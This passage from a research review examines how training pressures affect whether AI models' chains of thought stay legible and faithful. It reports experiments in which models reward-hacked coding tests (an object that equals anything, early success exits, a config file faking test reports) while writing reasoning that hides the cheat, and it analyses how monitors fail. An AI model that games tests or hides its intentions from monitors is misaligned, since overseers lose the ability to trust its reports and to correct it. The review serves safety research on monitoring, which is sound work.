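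Adapters might not prevent parametric spillover completely. When a model writes a tool call, it uses internal states that the reasoning adapter helped compute. Unless the training code blocks gradients through those states, a penalty on the tool call can still change the reasoning adapter.

Li and colleagues found that the gradients from reasoning and tool-call tokens were nearly orthogonal. To first order, a small step along one of two orthogonal gradients does not change the other objective. However, these gradients came from a task reward, and parametric spillover could still occur with other training signals. For example, a penalty for mentioning a particular subject could act on parameters that control the subject in both reasoning and tool calls.

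Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, use different rewards for the two segments. One reward trains the reasoning tokens, and another trains the tool calls and final answers. They point out that this does not make the segments independent, because the actions still depend on the reasoning and both share parameters. They therefore add gradient surgery. If the reasoning gradient $g_R$ and the action gradient $g_T$ have a negative inner product, the method removes the conflicting part of each. For the reasoning gradient the formula is

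$$\tilde g_R = g_R - \frac{g_R \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T \rVert^2}\,g_T$$

and the action gradient has a matching one.

On 95 tool-use tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 15 before training, 21 after training with the mask alone, 23 with surgery alone, and 25 with both. These are single runs, so the differences of two and four tasks between the combination and each method alone are weak evidence for either method. The design as it stands is also poorly suited to oversight because it directly grades the reasoning on keywords from the question and on the similarity of neighbouring sentences. Du and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could still use the resulting reasoning.

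### Would a strong reasoning weight block both routes?

A high $\beta_r$ opposes any drift in the reasoning, whatever its cause. The formulas for the best policy under two weights show how well this works for conditional spillover. The table applies them to the example of the model that copies an answer from a file, assuming the task reward is the same whether or not the model mentions the file. The last row assumes neither the grader's penalty nor the divergence penalty on the output counts against the reasoning.

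| Training | $\beta_r$ | $\beta_a$ | Reasoning mentions the file | Output mentions the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | | 50% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 12% |
| Strong penalty on reasoning | 5 | 0.5 | 48% | 18% |
| Strong penalty on outputs | 0.5 | 5 | 23% | 31% |
| Reward targeting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 19% |

Anchoring the reasoning does almost as well as reward targeting here. But it also cancels most of the incentive to reason better, whereas reward targeting cancels only the incentive that comes from the grader's penalty.

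Holding the outputs close to the reference model's makes conditional spillover worse, because the model then has to change its reasoning to avoid the grader's penalty. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to combine a high $\beta_a$ with a penalty on outputs.

The same formulas can't settle the question for parametric spillover, because in them the reasoning and the output can be adjusted separately. At the opposite extreme, one shared setting would control how often both segments mention the file. With no penalty on output divergence, a $\beta_r$ of 0.5 would let mentions fall to 12% in both, and a $\beta_r$ of 5 would hold both at 45%. The anchor would protect the reasoning only by preventing the change the developer wanted in the output. Real models lie between these extremes. Separate models or adapters would move them towards fully separate adjustment, where a strong anchor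 on the reasoning has little effect on the output.

All of this assumes that the reference model's reasoning is worth preserving. That was true in the terminal setting, because the model openly mentioned the script before the penalty took effect. In the word-limit task, the original reasoning was about obeying the limit. A strong $\beta_r$ would favour keeping that reasoning while the outputs learned to break the limit. Separating the signals would not remove this pressure, because it comes from the anchor itself.

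There is some evidence that a divergence penalty can cause a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared two training runs in which models learned to reward hack despite instructions not to. The model's reasoning matched its output only in the run without a KL penalty.

No published experiment appears to combine a strong $\beta_r$ with reward targeting or separate models. Anwar and colleagues come closest to the general idea by training each segment with its own gradient, but they apply the divergence penalty to the outputs. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues remove both the reward's gradient and the KL penalty from the answer tokens, which leaves a penalty only on the reasoning. However, that penalty has a weight of only 0.005, and their reward gives the model no incentive to hide anything. A useful test would need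 to include both tasks where the reference model already discloses the hack and tasks where the model learns the hack only during training. Anchoring the reasoning to the reference model should help with the first kind but could do harm with the second.

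## How far reasoning text drifts, and whether drift is what defeats monitors

Anchoring the reasoning limits what training can change, so it is worth doing only if unanchored reasoning drifts and the drift makes monitoring worse. Some models' reasoning drifts, while others' stays readable after what looks like similar training. The link between drift and worse monitoring is weaker. Several recent declines in monitorability have little to do with wording, because models can do more without writing anything down and clear reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

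### How legible the reasoning is

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) measured the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final responses. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Legibility also fell as questions became harder, so monitors may have the most trouble on hard tasks, where they matter most.

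To test whether the illegible text helped the model answer, Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. The missing text was evidently useful, but its odd wording may not have been, since the cut also removed any ordinary working mixed in with the odd words and left the model fewer tokens in which to compute. The explanations Jose discusses include steganography (information hidden in the choice of words), artifacts of training, and vestigial tokens, which do nothing useful but became common because they happened to appear in successful responses. An anchor that removed hidden information would lower accuracy, but removing vestigial tokens would barely affect it.

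Some heavy users of R1 say its reasoning is usually easy to read. They suspected that hosting companies had run the models badly in Jose's tests, though this does not seem to explain all the results. R1 is also a poor test of what outcome rewards do on their own, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on readable reasoning to fix problems it had seen in R1-Zero. R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning, and its weak penalty left the reasoning nearly free to drift.

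Switches between languages are easier to count. In OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the testing organization Apollo Research reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. That is about 11 tokens in every 2,000, compared with fewer than one for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English around them, so a multilingual monitor could probably still follow the text. They were more common where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

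None of this shows that illegible reasoning works better than English. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes rewarding a small model for reasoning that does not look like human mathematics, which is the opposite of an anchor. Against a strict monitor, the model never found reasoning that was both illegible and helpful.

### Training that makes reasoning more monitorable

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, through 800 steps of GRPO that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. In the main tests, the researchers added a hint to the prompt, and a monitor read the reasoning for signs that the hint had influenced the answer. They scored the results on Guan and colleagues' measure of monitorability, which runs from 0 to 1.

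The table gives the average gains for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
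| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column uses each model's best score in the first 300 steps, so random variation inflates it. The last column measures the change from that peak, which makes later training look a little worse than it was. Even so, the choice of training data clearly matters. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions, and significantly on code and on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

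Instruction-following tasks, which ask the model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most. They also helped when the researchers trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 on instruction following. Scores in these runs peaked at 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without instruction-following data. The two-stage runs were 400 steps longer, but extra steps on other data usually raised scores much less.

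Performance and monitorability were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was negative for several combinations of model and subject. Training with a longer context could raise performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. Training on very hard problems brought almost no gain.

The paper also examines possible causes inside the models. Monitorability rose as the models' responses became less varied and as their reasoning and answers drew more on the prompt through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. It often fell as the answers attended more to the reasoning. The gain therefore seems to come from reasoning and answers that both follow the prompt more closely, rather than from answers that depend more on the reasoning.

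A divergence penalty would resist this kind of improvement. Suppose the reference model mentions a hint in half of the cases where it uses one. The divergence at that choice is 0.368 nats whether training raises the share to 90% or lowers it to 10%. Because the penalty resists good and bad changes equally, it makes most sense for a developer who expects training to do more harm than good.

Guan and colleagues looked for such harm in large models and found that reinforcement learning did not materially lower monitorability in the frontier models of the time. They also found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Both findings predate the models that have caused the most concern.

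### The dispute over o3

The best-known example of strange reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. It wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and used words like "overshadow" and "marinade" where they made no obvious sense. Researchers disagree about whether this came from capability training, from later safety training, or partly from how people chose the published examples.

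Those who attribute drift to capability training argue that nothing in an outcome reward keeps a model's wording close to human language, so it drifts. Their best evidence is that versions of o3 saved before its safety training already used new terms in their reasoning and gave familiar words new meanings. R1-Zero, a model from another company, offers some support.

The same early versions mostly lacked the long runs of repeated words, which seem to have appeared after OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning directly to the reasoning as part of safety training. This surprised people on both sides of the dispute, who might have expected supervised examples to make the text more normal. The comparison is within one model, so it doesn't show that supervised safety training generally harms legibility.

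There is now less reason to suspect that o3's reasoning looks odd only because of which examples were published. Outsiders have read few of its transcripts, and people tend to publish the odd ones, but researchers studying scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers don't want) counted words across many transcripts. They found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were also more common on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in the tests for scheming, so they didn't appear only in unusual situations. One sceptic withdrew a suggestion that the published examples were about one in a thousand, but still doubted that the strangest passages were typical.

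A better sceptical argument is that reasoning from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies' models is closer to ordinary English than o3's, even though some of these models are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. If outcome rewards alone produced o3's style, it should be common. On this view the starting point matters most, because a model that begins with readable reasoning tends to keep it and one that learns from odd reasoning picks up the oddness. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used some of the same strange words as o3, as one would expect if they had learned from its reasoning or been built on the same base model.

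Claude's readable reasoning fits both this account and the rival one. Anthropic has said that it used to reward some properties of the reasoning directly and stopped with the Claude 4.5 generation. Models since then still learned from earlier models' reasoning before their reinforcement learning began. For several recent models, the grader accidentally saw the reasoning in some training episodes. So Claude's reasoning isn't evidence of what outcome rewards do to reasoning that nobody has graded.

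Developers rarely disclose enough to settle the same question for other models. If people who blame outcome rewards for unreadable reasoning can attribute every readable model to undisclosed pressure on its reasoning, no observation can count against their view. Training directly on the reasoning can also make it worse, as o3 shows.

The evidence that o3's wording drifted during capability training is fairly good. The evidence that the same would happen to most models is poor.

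An anchor's effect depends on which explanation is right. If the drift happens during reinforcement learning and the reference model uses "overshadow" about as often as web text does, each use at the highest rate reported for o3 would add roughly $\ln 60{,}000$, or 11 nats, to the divergence. A correctly implemented penalty would strongly discourage that. If the damage comes from later supervised training, a penalty during reinforcement learning can't prevent it, and the developer would have to add one to the later stage. If the model inherits its vocabulary from earlier training, the reference model already has it and the anchor would preserve it.

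### Models that need to write less

A model's reasoning can stay in plain English and still become less useful to a monitor, because the model no longer has to write as much of it. As models become able to do more without writing any reasoning (their no-CoT capability), more tasks fall outside Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, which applies only to computations too long to fit between one token and the next.

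OpenAI studied what affects this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. One was no-CoT capability, and the other was controllability, a model's ability to change its reasoning text on request. Different parts of development affected each:

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
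| Lower perplexity in the base model | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | Higher no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can raise controllability |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is almost the whole purpose of pretraining, so developers can't simply avoid this cause. OpenAI's researchers call both proxies imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

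draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the first row of the table. Across models, a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. The post also points to architecture. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Each extra pass allows more consecutive steps of computation with no text in between.

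Astra is the clearest case of a decline in a leading model. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also said the model does less of its thinking in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to report changes like this.

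The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar trends in its own tests. In one test, models solved mathematics problems without writing out their working, and the researchers estimated how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Nobody knows how well these times carry over to other kinds of thinking, such as planning to disable a test without being caught. But many cheats on coding tasks are simple, and a model may need far less than 40 minutes' worth of thought to plan one.

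AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In May, the institute had predicted in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of oversight would erode unless developers intervened. By December, some of the changes had come faster than it expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

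The findings on controllability are less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it in lower case or avoiding certain keywords. The models followed the reasoning instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to do so. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised these rates only slightly.

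In the same study, reinforcement learning on mathematics made one open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B, more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. The result probably depends on what the training rewards. Training only on mathematics problems doesn't reward a model for continuing to follow instructions about style, while a broader mix of tasks might teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its reasoning.

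Developers also differ widely. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, which nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't yet exist. A model that can control its reasoning on request won't necessarily hide its plans, but it has one less obstacle to doing so.

### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

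Even when a model can't solve a problem without reasoning, the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that it isn't enough to ask whether a task requires reasoning. They divide necessity into four levels, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis:

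- **Level 0:** The model might not need the reasoning at all. It may have settled on the diagnosis before writing anything, so the text could be a rationalization.
- **Level 1:** The model needs the reasoning to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory values, but it can take age into account separately in a single step.
- **Level 2:** The influence of age can't be separated from the reasoning. It might slightly bias many steps that are mainly about something else.
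- **Level 3:** The model has to spend a run of consecutive tokens mainly on the patient's age.

Their test compares how often the model gives a particular answer with and without one piece of information in the prompt. If the answer appears with probability $p_1$ when the information is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, then the information must have influenced at least this share of the answers given when it was present:

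$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Good chains of thought should mention the influence in at least a fraction $R$ of responses. The monitorability score is the share of responses that mention it, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 60% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 45% of the time when it doesn't. Then $R$ is (60 − 45)/60, or 25%. If only 1% of the correct responses mention that sex made a difference, the score is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04.

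For Level 1, Bürger and colleagues count only cases where the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning, which rules out that it had already chosen the answer and justified it afterwards. They tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found failures at Levels 0, 1 and 2. On a hard diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

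The calculation assumes that adding the information does not make the model reach the answer more often by other routes. It also treats any sizeable influence as important enough to mention. That is debatable for a patient's sex, which is often relevant to a diagnosis and which a doctor might use without mentioning it. But a monitor also needs to catch improper influences, and nothing in the experiment suggests that these would be easier to see.

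The result limits the argument from necessity but doesn't refute it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3, where the model has to spend enough consecutive tokens on the property in question. They make exceptions for models that have learned to satisfy a monitor, can control their reasoning well or write illegibly. A complicated sabotage plan could well be at Level 3, but a bias towards one kind of patient or a quick decision to special-case a test probably isn't.

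Outcome rewards don't close this gap. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer and whether a verifier can reach a clear answer from the reasoning. As the title indicates, training for correct answers doesn't guarantee that reasoning will do well on either measure.

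Earlier training can affect whether a model's reasoning is faithful. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares chess models that learned from different examples before reinforcement learning. Models taught to predict the best move directly played strongly after reinforcement learning, but their reasoning was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models taught with sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves. Changing the data was enough to make the reasoning faithful, so the developers didn't need to keep its wording from drifting.

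### Which losses a wording penalty could address

A strong $\beta_r$ would have very different effects on these problems:

| Loss | Where it comes from | Likely effect of a strong $\beta_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Odd words and mixed languages | Reinforcement learning | Restrains them if the reference model is readable |
| Odd words and mixed languages | Earlier training | Preserves them |
| Plans that the model no longer mentions | Reinforcement learning | Weak resistance |
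| Higher no-CoT capability | Pretraining and architecture | None |
| More control over the reasoning | Reinforcement learning and model-generated data | Uncertain |
| Influences that the reasoning never mentioned | The reference model | Preserves the omission |

The penalty is strongest against changes that a reader would notice immediately. Suppose a reference model switches to a non-Latin script as rarely as GPT-5, and training makes the model switch as often as GPT-5.3-Codex. Over 2,000 tokens of reasoning, that change alone adds about 28 nats of divergence, so a budget of 20 nats would prevent some of the switching.

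A much more serious loss for monitors can add far less divergence. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the training process could see the reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run, hiding the reasoning from the training process addressed the cause directly, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If the reference model discloses its hacks at the starting rate, the change to the final rate can add as little as about 0.22 nats per hack. An anchor loose enough to allow useful learning would do little to prevent it.

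Reasoning can also stay readable when a model's behaviour changes a lot. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger model's actions while leaving the reasoning empty. A KL loss on the models' own text limited their drift. When the models could reason again, they reasoned in their own style but acted like the stronger model. On AppWorld, a test of long tasks that involve several apps, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 12% to 25%.

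This is close to the plan of keeping the reasoning fixed while changing the outputs, except that the model was trained by imitation instead of with a reward. The result was good for capability. Nobody tested the reasoning with a monitor, so it may have described the new behaviour accurately, but its familiar style would have given an overseer no warning that the model now acted differently.

No-CoT capability is harder for a penalty to limit because most of it exists before reinforcement learning begins. The reference model has the same capability, so using it adds no divergence. At best, a penalty could preserve the model's habit of writing plans down when it doesn't need to. Even this protection is limited, because if the reference model would stop reasoning at some point 1% of the time, always stopping there adds only 4.6 nats, whether the missing text is 200 tokens long or 20,000. Shorter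 reasoning also has fewer tokens on which to diverge. Developers who want to keep the habit might do better to avoid rewarding brevity, since training for compressed reasoning can make a model less monitorable, as it did in one of the experiments by Anwar and colleagues.

If the reference model's reasoning already leaves out an influence, anchoring to that model works against the overseer by preserving the omission. In the diagnosis example, the reasoning mentions the patient's sex 1% of the time but should mention it at least 25% of the time. Raising the rate to 25% would add about 0.6 nats of divergence, which a strong $\beta_r$ would discourage. The guided teacher that Fu and colleagues used would be a better reference here than a copy of the starting model.

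A developer whose monitor starts missing more cases could check whether the wording is hard to interpret or the information is missing before raising $\beta_r$. One test is to give the same reasoning to a monitor that can interpret the model's odd vocabulary, or to one that handles more languages. If the wording is at fault, this should recover most of the lost accuracy. If accuracy hardly improves, the information probably isn't in the text, and holding the wording closer to the reference model would help only if the reference model's reasoning included it.

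## Whether holding the wording holds the meaning

A divergence penalty can itself cause information to be missing from a model's reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open-weight models on coding tasks with loopholes to see whether learning to cheat there would make the models misbehave elsewhere. They incidentally found that one model, Olmo-3-32b, cheated while giving honest-looking reasoning when its training included a KL penalty, but not otherwise.

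In June, the same researchers at UK AISI published follow-up runs. These are the most direct evidence so far on whether keeping a model's wording close to a reference also keeps it true to what the model does.

### Cheating behind honest-looking reasoning

The tasks came from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model wrote its reasoning between tags and then submitted a program. Passing the tests had a weight of 4 in the reward, and using the tags correctly had a weight of 1. The researchers chose problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time, and left three loopholes open:

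- The program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- The program can exit with a success code before the tests run.
- The program can add a configuration file that changes the test report to show a pass.

The system prompt explained these loopholes and told the model not to use them. Cheating earned no more reward than an honest solution, but honest solutions were so rare that cheating was nearly the only way to earn the larger part of the reward.

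A language model then judged whether the reasoning matched the program. It counted reasoning as unfaithful if the model being judged worked earnestly on the problem but then submitted a cheat, or discussed a cheat but then didn't use it.

UK AISI trained Olmo-3-32b with three random seeds, with and without a penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, and kept everything else the same. It also trained Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed. The models learned to cheat in both conditions, but the reasoning differed:

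| Model | Divergence penalty | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32b | None | Little or none |
| Olmo-3-32b | All tokens | Nearly all |
| Olmo-3-32b | Outputs only | About half |
| Olmo-3-32b | All tokens, plus a small deduction for unfaithful reasoning | Almost none |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | None | About 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | All tokens | Nearly 100% |

The Qwen runs show that a penalty is not the only cause of silent cheating. Most of that model's reasoning was unfaithful even without a penalty, perhaps because its earlier training included correct reasoning on similar problems. Adding the penalty made the reasoning somewhat less faithful.

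The output-only run matters most for the choice of segment weights. AISI writes in one sentence of the post that this run penalized divergence only on the reasoning, but describes a penalty on the outputs in the section heading, the figure caption and the stated conclusion. AISI reports no run with a penalty on the reasoning alone, so these experiments don't directly test the plan of anchoring only the reasoning, although they are a strong warning about it.

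The run is also evidence against holding only the outputs. Half of the reasoning was still unfaithful, compared with little or none without a penalty. Parametric spillover from the program text might explain this, but AISI doesn't test that, and the difference could partly be chance.

The deduction for unfaithful reasoning worked best, though it was only 0.5, compared with 4 for a successful cheat. But the same judge set the deduction and measured the result, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. AISI is unsure whether training directly for faithfulness has side effects that would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

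### Why a weak penalty was enough

The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss and was far too weak to stop the cheating. If the reference model would use a loophole in one of every 50 attempts, using it every time adds $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, of divergence. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, that is a penalty of 0.08. Even a reward of 1 would be more than ten times as large.

Stronger penalties don't reliably stop reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge, a second language model that scores responses. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and no penalty. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

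If the model can cheat equally well whether or not its reasoning mentions the loophole, both kinds of reasoning earn the same reward, so even a very small divergence penalty can determine which kind the model writes.

UK AISI explains this with a framework that Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2026. It splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning text:

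$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{cot}}$$

The effect on monitoring depends on how the two parts relate:

- **Aligned:** Text that scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ also helps the model earn $R_{\text{out}}$. A reward for sound mathematical steps is an example.
- **Orthogonal:** Some text scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ and also describes how the model earns $R_{\text{out}}$. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still write that it is going to cheat.
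- **In conflict:** Text that scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ can't describe how the model earns $R_{\text{out}}$. This happens when the tests reward cheating and a monitor penalizes any mention of it.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds of reward. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may be why some earlier attempts to make models hide their reasoning failed.

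AISI's runs had no explicit $R_{\text{cot}}$ beyond the reward for using the tags, which stopped mattering once the model had learned the format. But the KL penalty acts as an implicit one, because it effectively deducts a little reward for every reasoning token that the trained model favours more than the reference model does. The reference model rarely writes about loopholes, so sentences about them lose reward.

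Which of the three relations applies therefore depends on the reference model. If its reasoning described the cheat whenever it cheated, the penalty would favour reasoning that fits the cheat. AISI's reference model mostly wrote honest attempts at a solution, which can't describe an early exit.

The framework mainly covers cases where the model does important computation in its reasoning. AISI adds the case where it doesn't need to:

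| Loophole available | Model can cheat without reasoning about it | KL penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No cheating, and faithful reasoning |
| Yes | No | Either | Open cheating, because the reward for working out the cheat outweighs the penalty |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent cheating |
| Yes | Yes | No | Open cheating by default, though the reasoning may drift |

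The last row fits Olmo-3-32b but not Qwen-2.5-32b, whose reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without a penalty. This suggests that only some models cheat openly by default.

Another possible cause is memorization, because the same three cheats worked on every problem and a model could learn to submit one without reasoning about it. But the Olmo runs without a penalty had the same loopholes, and those models kept describing their cheats. AISI favors the explanation that the penalty suppressed the descriptions. The reasoning diverged much less from the reference model in the unfaithful run than in the run with a deduction for unfaithfulness, which supports this explanation.

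The two explanations are compatible. A model might first find a cheat by reasoning about it, then learn to use it without the reasoning. The penalty would then remove reasoning that no longer increases the reward. AISI suggests developers look for this sequence in their own training records.

### An invented example

The formulas for the best policy under two weights show when an ideal penalty would hide a cheat. In this invented example, the reference model mentions a hack in 1% of its reasoning. After mentioning the hack, it carries it out 90% of the time. After all other reasoning, it hacks 2% of the time. A hack earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the output weight $\beta_a$ is 0.05.

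At that output weight, the trained model hacks almost every time, whatever its reasoning says. The table therefore shows how often the reasoning mentions the hack after training. The second row differs only in assuming that the reference model almost never hacks without mentioning it.

| How often the reference model hacks after reasoning that doesn't mention it | $\beta_r = 0.0125$ | $\beta_r = 0.05$ | $\beta_r = 0.2$ |
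|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nearly 100% | 31% | 2.5% |
| One in a million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 24% |

In the first row, always hacking silently adds 3.9 nats of divergence to the output and almost none to the reasoning. Always hacking openly adds 4.6 nats to the reasoning and 0.1 to the output. Raising the reasoning weight $\beta_r$ therefore increases the penalty on hacking openly but barely changes the penalty on hacking silently. When the reasoning weight is four times the output weight, a monitor that looks for mentions of the hack would miss more than 97% of the hacks.

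In the second row, a silent hack adds 13.8 nats to the output divergence, which strongly favours writing about the hack first. Equal weights lead to almost complete disclosure, but a reasoning weight of 0.2 still leaves about three-quarters of the hacks undisclosed. A strong anchor can hide even a hack that the reference model would hardly ever perform without reasoning about it. Better no-CoT capability, which OpenAI links to better pretraining, moves hacks from the second row towards the first.

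The column for equal weights shows the effect of a uniform penalty. This penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor, so the ratio of open to silent hacks stays the same as in the reference model. In the first row, 0.9% of the reference model's responses are open hacks and 1.98% are silent ones, so 31% of its hacks are open. An ideal uniform penalty keeps exactly that share, a stronger weight on the reasoning lowers it, and a weaker one raises it.

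This makes AISI's results puzzling, because its penalty was uniform. By the formula, the trained model should have been about as open about cheating as the reference model was in the rare cases where it cheated. Perhaps the reference model mostly cheated silently. Or perhaps training did not reach the ideal, and the way AISI applied the penalty gives a specific reason to suspect this.

AISI put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does. Yao and colleagues showed that a token-by-token penalty in the loss gives the reasoning no credit for reducing the divergence of the output that follows. In the invented example, the model has almost no reason to mention the hack except this credit, because it earns nearly the same reward either way. If training leaves out the credit but otherwise follows the formulas, mentions of the hack settle at about 1% in both rows, at all three values of $\beta_r$. A uniform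 penalty in common training code could therefore hide cheating about as well as a very strong anchor on the reasoning.

The output-only run slightly supports this account. With $\beta_r$ at zero, an ideal output penalty would push the model to mention the hack nearly every time, because mentioning it makes the hack a likely continuation. A penalty in the loss does not push the model to do this, and the observed rate was only about 50%. Yao and colleagues' method does penalize each token for later divergence, so repeating AISI's experiment with it would be an easy way to test the account. If unfaithful reasoning became much rarer, the training code would be responsible for much of the problem.

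The example is also far simpler than real reasoning, which can mention a hack clearly, vaguely or in a few words among thousands. Training could reduce the penalty by making the mention less explicit without removing it.

### Does the penalty count as training on the reasoning?

Many safety researchers want developers to avoid training on the reasoning. The best-known evidence for this rule comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025), which measured how much reading the reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-4o monitor. During the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, two simple cheats spread to nearly every coding environment. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the instances, while one that saw only the actions and outputs caught 60%. The researchers fixed the bugs behind both cheats,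 and the cheating rate fell steeply.

The same paper describes the experiment in which OpenAI penalized reasoning that a monitor had flagged. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor eventually caught almost none of the remaining cheats. Early in training there was only improvement. In ordinary training, where nobody knows the true rate of cheating, it would be hard to tell when to stop.

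Baker and colleagues also listed subtler pressures. Developers might fix only the bugs that a monitor of the reasoning reveals, which would let cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention spread. Users might rate answers partly on a summary of the reasoning. The list also includes supervised examples, penalties on length, and spillover from rules about the answers, but not a divergence penalty.

OpenAI's rule is narrower and prohibits directly grading the reasoning when the company trains reasoning models. OpenAI kept this rule after these experiments but later found that it had broken it by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system detected that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though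 it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

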